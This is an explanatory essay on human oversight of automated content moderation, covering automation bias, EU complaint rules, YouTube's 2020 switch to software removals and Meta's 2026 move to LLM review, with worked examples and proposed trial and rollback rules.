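Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The work is similar to content moderation, though the experiment did not study moderation itself. A moderation tool that asks for a written reason only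 when the reviewer overrules the software makes it easier to agree than to disagree.

LLMs could make the problem worse because they can give a fluent explanation with every verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about LLMs that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research which found that explanations can increase people's over-reliance on a machine, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

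Suggestions can still improve moderators' judgement. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 participants judged conflicts in which one side had more power than the other, some of them with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. The suggestions weakened four of the biases the researchers found in unaided moderators and eliminated a fifth, but strengthened another and introduced a new one. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions in advance from real moderators' judgements and chosen good ones, so the study shows how people respond to sound advice with an AI label but provides little evidence of how they respond when the AI is wrong.

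Whether showing reviewers the AI's verdict helps depends largely on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reviewers working alone make 100 mistakes in 1,000 posts. When they see the AI's verdicts, they correct half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrule 2% of the right ones. If the AI is wrong on 50 posts, reviewers miss 25 of its mistakes and add 19 of their own, for a total of 44. If it is wrong on 200 posts, they miss 100 and add 16, for a total of 116, which is worse than working alone. The AI is weakest on borderline posts, so showing its verdict is most likely to make decisions worse there.

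For these posts, the tool could first show context, such as a translation, the earlier messages or the relevant policy clause, without a verdict. The reviewer decides, then sees the model's answer and can reconsider. This takes longer, but the platform gets an independent human label for each post and can count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's.

A platform can also test reviewers directly. For example, it could put 400 old posts with settled answers back into the queue, half without a model verdict and half with a wrong one. If reviewers get 90% right without the verdict and 70% right with it, showing the verdict lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points on posts that the model gets wrong.

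### What the EU requires for complaints

Over-reliance also matters legally in the EU. Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Software can still recommend rejecting a complaint and leave a person to confirm it, and someone who spends five seconds on each could confirm more than 5,700 in an eight-hour shift. That might satisfy the wording of the rule while giving users very little of the human judgement it seems meant to provide.

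An initial notice of illegal content falls under different rules, which allow automated decisions if the platform discloses them. Facebook handles all these notices manually, which is stricter than the DSA requires. This is also affordable, since the 654,000 user notices came to about 3,600 a day, and at five minutes each, some 38 people on shift each day could read them all. But the commitment covers only formal notices of illegal content, not ordinary reports that a post breaks Facebook's own rules or complaints about removals.

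Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to handle complaints across Facebook and Instagram combined. The median was the same for people whose content Meta restricted and for people whose reports it rejected, but it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

The speed doesn't show whether a person decided, either. Facebook received about 8 million complaints in those six months about removed posts, terminated accounts and rejected reports on posts, or 44,000 a day. At two minutes each, around 184 people on shift each day could decide them all, and Meta could provide that many. Software that settled easy complaints at once and left the rest to people could produce the same median. To show which happened, Meta would have to publish how long reviewers had each complaint open and how long the slowest tenth of users waited, with separate figures for complaints it rejected.

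Complaints may succeed less often when a person was involved in the original decision. Facebook demoted posts for violence and incitement entirely by software, and lifted about 60 of these demotions per 100 complaints. For removals in the same category, most of which involved a person from the start, it restored 16 posts per 100 complaints. The gap for hateful conduct was similar, at 46 compared with 12. Complaints about demotions of fact-checked misinformation rarely succeeded, at about 4 per 100. Software applied most of these demotions too, but each presumably relied on a fact-checker's earlier judgement of the claim.

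One would expect this pattern if complaints often prompt the first human review of a purely automated decision. It isn't proof, because Meta can demote content that breaks no rule and may be more willing to lift a demotion.

### Taking a dispute outside the platform

Users in the EU who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

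The 52% covers a tiny and unusual group of decisions. Over two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and won about 30% of the time, leaving about 115 million unsuccessful complaints. If the 1,800 cases come from the same two years, as Pingen writes, about one unsuccessful complaint in 64,000 reached a dispute body. Even if they came from only six months, the rate would be about one in 16,000. People who go that far probably have better cases than most, and the bodies can turn away disputes outside their remit.

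The reversal rate is also calculated from resolved disputes, which may be fewer than the cases reviewed. A body might find for the user because the platform never sent it the post, and that outcome is better evidence of the platform's cooperation than of its judgement. It would help to know how often the bodies saw the content and disagreed with the platform. Still, if outsiders who see the content reverse close to half of the decisions, the platforms' own appeal reviewers are missing mistakes that someone new to the case can find.

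### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

Meta's Oversight Board published its first review of a disabled account on 4 June 2026. In *Multiple Case Decision* (2026), the Board agreed that Meta was right to permanently disable an Instagram account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. But it had concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts, and set out principles for Meta and other platforms.

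Those concerns came partly from public comments. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, many people told the Board that they had been unable to appeal or had never received an explanation. Many also thought that software had made the decisions, even on appeals about long-standing accounts with large followings. People who write to the Board mostly have a grievance, and they couldn't tell who had handled their appeals because Meta had given them no way to find out.

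Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that Meta's Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and wants Meta to tell them when it has used AI to penalise their account. The Board also suggests adding information about bans to Meta's transparency reports. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the Board recommended human review of difficult appeals. Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on the account, but it can decline this wider advice.

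The written explanation may be the most valuable of these changes. Like the father in San Francisco, a user may know facts that don't appear on the platform, for example that a "threat" was a quote from a song the recipient had written. Explanations can also reveal an unclear rule if many users have misread a clause in the same way.

Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Employees who spoke to the Guardian in November 2026, after cuts to moderation teams, said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision, according to Infobae. Both statements could be true if software rejects most users' appeals before the final stage. Repro Uncensored, a group that records online censorship, found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases from early 2026 in which users reported appealing, and it is unknown whether a person wrote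 any of those replies. The group collects cases from people who believe a platform has censored them, so the share of appeals that get a reply may be quite different among all users.

Meta could afford to have a person consider every appeal against a serious ban. Leaving out account integrity and fraud, Facebook received about 844,000 complaints from the EU about terminated accounts in the first half of 2025, and restored 31 accounts for every 100 complaints. If each complaint took ten minutes, 97 people on shift could read them all, including whatever the users had written in their defence.

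## Moving a category from human reviewers to software

A tier suits a category only as long as the facts that justified it remain true. Software improves, rules change and spammers adapt, so a platform will sometimes want software to make decisions that people now make. The savings come immediately, but the mistakes appear later and mostly harm users. The platform should therefore test the software first and decide beforehand what would make it return the decisions to human reviewers.

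### A trial on the same posts

In the fairest test, the software and the current reviewers classify the same posts without seeing each other's answers. A panel of experts then decides the right answer for each post. The panel should not consist of the reviewers whose past decisions trained the software, because they would count the habits it learned from them as correct.

In this invented trial, 610 of 2,000 posts break the rules:

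| | Reviewers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 510 | 561 |
| Violating posts missed | 100 | 49 |
| Innocent posts removed | 60 | 90 |
| All mistakes | 160 | 139 |

The software catches 10% more violations than the reviewers and makes 13% fewer mistakes, but it removes 50% more innocent posts. Whether that is an improvement depends on the category. With the spam weights used earlier, where a wrong removal counts as 5 and a miss as 1, the damage from mistakes is 400 for the reviewers and 499 for the software. If a miss were five times as bad as a wrong removal, the damage would be 560 for the reviewers and 335 for the software. The platform should therefore compare the expected damage from each, after subtracting the savings on reviews from the software's total.

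The trial is also too small to show that the software is better. Suppose the reviewers and the software both got the same 60 posts wrong. Then the reviewers alone got 100 others wrong, and the software alone got 79 wrong. The margin of error for the difference of 21 is 1.96 × √(100 + 79), or about 26, so the software may be no better than the reviewers. A trial would need about 6,400 posts to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size.

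A trial that uses only the review queue can't show what both methods miss, because the queue contains mostly posts that the old software flagged or users reported. The platform should also include a random sample of posts that were neither flagged nor reported, with extra posts from the higher score bands, as in an audit of misses.

The software needs a separate result for each language. With 24 languages and 14 categories there are 336 trials, and if the software were exactly as good as the reviewers in every one, about eight would still show it as better by chance. If the software passes in a language, it should pass again on new posts before it replaces reviewers there. Where a platform has no reviewers for a language, the software could easily beat the current method, so it should have to meet a fixed standard for precision and recall instead.

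### Starting small and going back

After a successful trial and a period in log mode, the software can take over a random tenth of the category's posts, then half, then nearly all. It is worth leaving about 5% with people permanently. In a category with 40,000 posts a day, that is 2,000 posts, which roughly two people can review in a day at 30 seconds per post.

The platform can compare the software's removals with those people make in this remaining share. If people remove 1,000 of these posts a day and seven of each day's removals are later reversed on appeal, there are about 49 reversals a week. Software with twice that reversal rate would have about 98 from the same number of removals, so the platform would notice the difference within about a week of the appeals being decided. A new scam or news event affects both groups of posts, which makes it easier to tell a software fault from the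 effects of such an event.

The conditions for going back might look like this:

| What happens | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| Audited precision falls more than a point below the target | People review removals again in the affected language or category |
| Reversals on appeal run at twice the rate for the human-reviewed share | The same, until an audit explains the gap |
| Sampled misses rise clearly above those in the human-reviewed share | People review the score band where the misses occur |
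| The rule changes, or the platform replaces the model | The software returns to log mode until it passes again |
| The software takes an action reserved for people, such as reporting a user | The platform blocks that action everywhere the same day |

The one-point gap in the first row keeps a category with a true precision of exactly 95% from switching between software and human review with every sample. For more serious harms, the platform should return to human review on weaker evidence of software errors, since a few unnecessary weeks of human review do little harm by comparison.

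Three people should sign off before a category moves to lighter oversight: the owner of the rule, the head of a measurement team that doesn't report to the software's developers, and the manager who would have to find reviewers if the move failed. This prevents anyone whose budget benefits from approving the move alone. If the category involves bans or reports to the police, a senior lawyer or child safety specialist should sign too. Restoring the earlier level of oversight should need only one signature, from whoever is on duty.

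That signature helps only if there are enough reviewers. Reviewing all 40,000 posts a day takes about 42 people on shift. If the platform has kept ten, they can review 9,600 a day. If hiring and training the rest takes eight weeks, about 1.7 million posts will go unreviewed. The cheapest safeguard is probably to train reviewers from other categories, who can switch within a day, and have them practise on the 5% of posts that people still review.

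### YouTube without its reviewers in 2020

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. Until then, software had found potentially harmful videos and sent them to people for a decision. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let software remove more videos by itself and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check.

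YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020. Tubefilter (2020) puts the previous quarter's total at 6.1 million, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The Next Web's *YouTube removes record number of videos after increasing role of AI* (2020) reports that automated systems flagged 10.85 million of the 11.4 million, but not how many of those the software removed without human review.

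Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap. Removals also roughly doubled, and just under 3% of them led to an appeal in both quarters. More worrying than the rise in appeals is that the share that succeeded went from 25% to 50%, so reversals rose from about 7 to 14 per 1,000 removals. If the earlier kind of removal continued to produce the same number of appeals and reversals, about 75% of the additional appeals succeeded.

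These figures don't give the error rate, because so few users appealed. But YouTube also said that its reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos in an ordinary quarter. If software had removed just two million such videos in the second quarter, more than one removal in six would have been wrong. Nieman Lab (2020) quotes a Financial Times report that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rules.

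Child safety videos got less human review. For this category and violent extremism, YouTube accepted lower accuracy so that it would miss fewer violations, and it says that removals of suspected content more than tripled. TheWrap reports that child safety removals doubled while violent extremism removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, so the two accounts probably group the videos differently. The child safety category was broad and included dares and challenges that were posted innocently but might endanger minors.

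This was a defensible choice for removals. When review is impossible, the rule that does the least expected harm is to remove a post if its probability of violating policy is above W/(W + M), which is low when a miss (M) does much more damage than a wrong removal (W). The same reasoning does not extend to penalties. YouTube generally issued no strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost a user their channel, for videos removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence in the violation. It also put more staff on appeals. Treating removals and strikes differently probably prevented a good deal of harm, although YouTube's account does not explain how it handled CyberTips.

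Videos also came down faster. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, credited AI for the low view counts. Measuring how much removal without review contributed would require the same figures for an earlier quarter, when software was already finding most of the videos that were removed.

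By September YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. Mohan conceded that machines could find potentially harmful videos but were worse at deciding which to remove, according to Search Engine Journal's *youtube removed twice as many videos after switch to ai moderation*. The return was partial. As reviewers became available, YouTube assigned them to the areas where they would have the most impact. YouTube could do this within months largely because it had sent many of its reviewers home rather than dismissing them.

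The episode is limited evidence of how current software would perform, because YouTube made the change in an emergency, without a trial, using models much weaker than today's LLMs. It is better evidence of what happens when a company removes human review from software designed to have it.

### Meta's plan and its rule

Meta's current move is planned, which gives the company more time to test. By 2025 it was claiming that LLMs were performing "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (WBHM, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors.

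Meta says it will let AI decide first only after the technology has reliably outperformed existing systems in all of the company's tests. It compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks. After launch, it tracks accuracy and looks for unexpected changes. People still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make what Meta calls the most complex, high-impact decisions. These include final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to law enforcement.

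These commitments are sensible, but Meta has not published the benchmarks, the size of the tests, the languages they cover or who approves moving a category to software. It is also unclear whether "existing systems" means old classifiers or experienced reviewers, who are harder to outperform.

The words "all of our tests" are hard to interpret without those details. Suppose a system really made 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers in each of 24 languages, with the same error rates as in the invented trial. If Meta tested it on 2,000 posts per language, chance variation in the results would mean that it beat the reviewers in all 24 less than a quarter of the time. To approve such a system reliably, a company that applied the rule literally would need either very large tests or only a few of them.

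The list of decisions kept for people also has gaps. For disabled accounts, it covers only the final decision on an appeal, not the original ban. It omits ordinary removals and appeals against them. The same announcement introduced an AI support assistant that explains why Meta took a post down and the appeal options, usually responding within five seconds. That may help users who can't find the appeal form, but it adds another step before they reach a person.

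### Half of the review requests

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the share would pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) adds that the shift also covers adverts. According to The Decoder, LLMs replaced the first half in 2025, which would mean that Meta made much of the move before publishing its rule for doing so. Other summaries of the Financial Times article describe only the situation in June.

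The 90% refers to requests, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff. The share of requests and the share of staff can differ a lot because software takes the easy posts first. If 9,000 of 10,000 requests take 20 seconds each and the other 1,000 take five minutes each, handing the 9,000 to software removes 90% of the requests but only about 38% of the work. A company that then cut its staff by 90% would have far too few people for the hard cases.

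The shift should save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports complaints inside the company that the rollout is too fast and has too few performance measures. Meta rejects these complaints.

Staff also have instructions to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. A change like this should send a category back to log mode, because a test of one model is weak evidence about another. Meta's rule that every model must pass before deployment would cover the switch, but it is unclear which model produced the results Meta cites.

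### Meta's evidence

Meta says its new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" in its latest tests, and found 10% more actual violations. For example, if reviewers got 10% of posts wrong, the software would get 8.7% wrong. That improvement would be worthwhile across billions of posts, though small for any single user.

The main difficulty is that Meta has not published its method. The invented trial at the start of this section produced exactly these two percentages, yet its software removed 50% more innocent posts than the reviewers did. If Meta counts only wrong removals as "mistakes", as its wording may imply, this problem does not arise and the result is much better for users. Meta could settle the question by publishing the four numbers in such a table for each category and language.

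The March announcement gave some more specific results, but they measure different things:

- The result for adult sexual solicitation mentioned earlier, with twice the violations caught and far fewer mistakes, is the closest to a trial against people.
- One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. This is evidence of better recall, but a count of successes doesn't show how many innocent messages or sites the system blocked.
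- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. That probably reflects fewer fake accounts, although reports can also fall because reporting becomes harder.
- Views of adverts with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% after wider testing of another system. This is a useful measure of harm, but the reduction is much smaller than the other headline numbers.

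Software also has an advantage in detecting scams and impersonation. It can connect a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, when a reviewer who sees each change separately would find nothing wrong. Software's success with them is a good reason to move those categories, but only a weak reason to move hateful conduct, where the decision depends on irony, dialect and who is speaking.

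Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. In languages that had almost no moderation, even mediocre software may find serious violations that nobody would have caught. But the 98% figure doesn't measure accuracy, and Meta will find it hardest to recruit people who can check the results in these languages.

### What employees and campaigners can show

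Employees gave the Guardian a very different account in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams", and one said that certain teams they had tried to contact no longer existed. Summaries of the article differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae reports that they were reduced to a half or a third.

Anonymous employees are good sources on staffing because they know whether their colleagues still respond. They can also identify kinds of error, such as the misread context they described in languages other than English, but they can't establish how common those errors are because staff mostly hear about decisions that went wrong. Their accounts are therefore compatible with Meta's averages, but they cast doubt on whether Meta has kept enough reviewers to return a category to human review.

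The order in which Meta made its decisions gives some reason to worry. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Reuters investigation into a company-wide plan to shrink many teams by 60%, on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. The plan was not specific to moderation. But if a company sets its staffing target before the test results arrive, whoever runs the test will be under pressure to find that the software passed.

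Repro Uncensored, which records online censorship, counted 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae, citing Tech Times' description of the group's report, attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while some other coverage attributes all 657 to Meta. The smaller figure is more plausible because it comes with a breakdown. Meta accounted for 210 cases in all of 2025, so 514 in six months would be almost five times the 2025 rate.

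Such a rise is worth investigating, but it may partly reflect more people knowing where to complain. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that collects similar cases, reports in its *Quarterly Report APRIL* (2026) that its count fell from 307 in May to 114 in June, and warns that changes in reporting activity may explain the drop. Repro Uncensored's total also includes more than two months before Meta's March announcement. The cases can show that particular people lost accounts or posts and, with enough documentation, that particular decisions were wrong, but they can't give an error rate or show that software rather than a person made the decision.

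Unanswered appeals also predate the new systems. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study of cases submitted to 7amleh between 2021 and 2025, which found that Meta did not respond to nearly half of the 2,828 appeals the group filed for users. A fair comparison would need reply rates for the same kinds of case before and after March 2026.

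### TikTok, YouTube and outside checks

TikTok has less left to automate, since software already made about 94% of its EU removals in the first half of 2026. Even so, the number of its EU moderators had fallen by 41% in two years, while Meta's fell by about 23% between its March and August 2026 reports. TikTok's remaining moderators made roughly six million removals in that half-year, or about nine each per day. They clearly spend most of their time on other work, such as clearing videos and deciding appeals, so the automated share of removals is a poor guide to how many moderators TikTok needs.

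YouTube says that human reviewers assess the videos users flag, at all hours, but whether people also decide appeals is disputed. In October 2025, people whose technology tutorials YouTube had removed complained that it rejected their appeals within about a minute. YouTube denied using AI to decide them. Rejections that fast could have come from software or from a person who barely looked at the appeal.

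In 2025, the European Commission accused Facebook and Instagram of making illegal content hard to flag. A platform that moves a category to software and relies on user reports to decide when to bring back human reviewers will react too late if users can't easily report what the software misses.

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body rather than a regulator, sees some individual moderation decisions. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Euronews. The German article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) reports that platforms supplied the content in just under 3,000 of the more than 10,000 cases the centre decided, and that the centre disagreed with the platforms in 59% of those. When a platform did not supply the content, the user won automatically.

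In hate speech cases where the platform had left a reported post up, the Centre thought TikTok was wrong 83% of the time, Instagram 74%, Facebook 61% and YouTube 58%. People choose which disputes to bring, so these figures are not error rates and don't show which platform moderates worst. But they suggest that a platform should check how much hate speech its moderation misses before moving the category to software, because appeals that come mostly from people whose posts were removed would not reveal those misses.

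An outside check would be most useful for account bans, given Meta's promise that people will decide the final appeal. Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 admissible complaints about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Users won about a third of the account cases that the Centre could examine. That may mean most bans are justified, or that Meta supplied the content mainly when it had a strong case.
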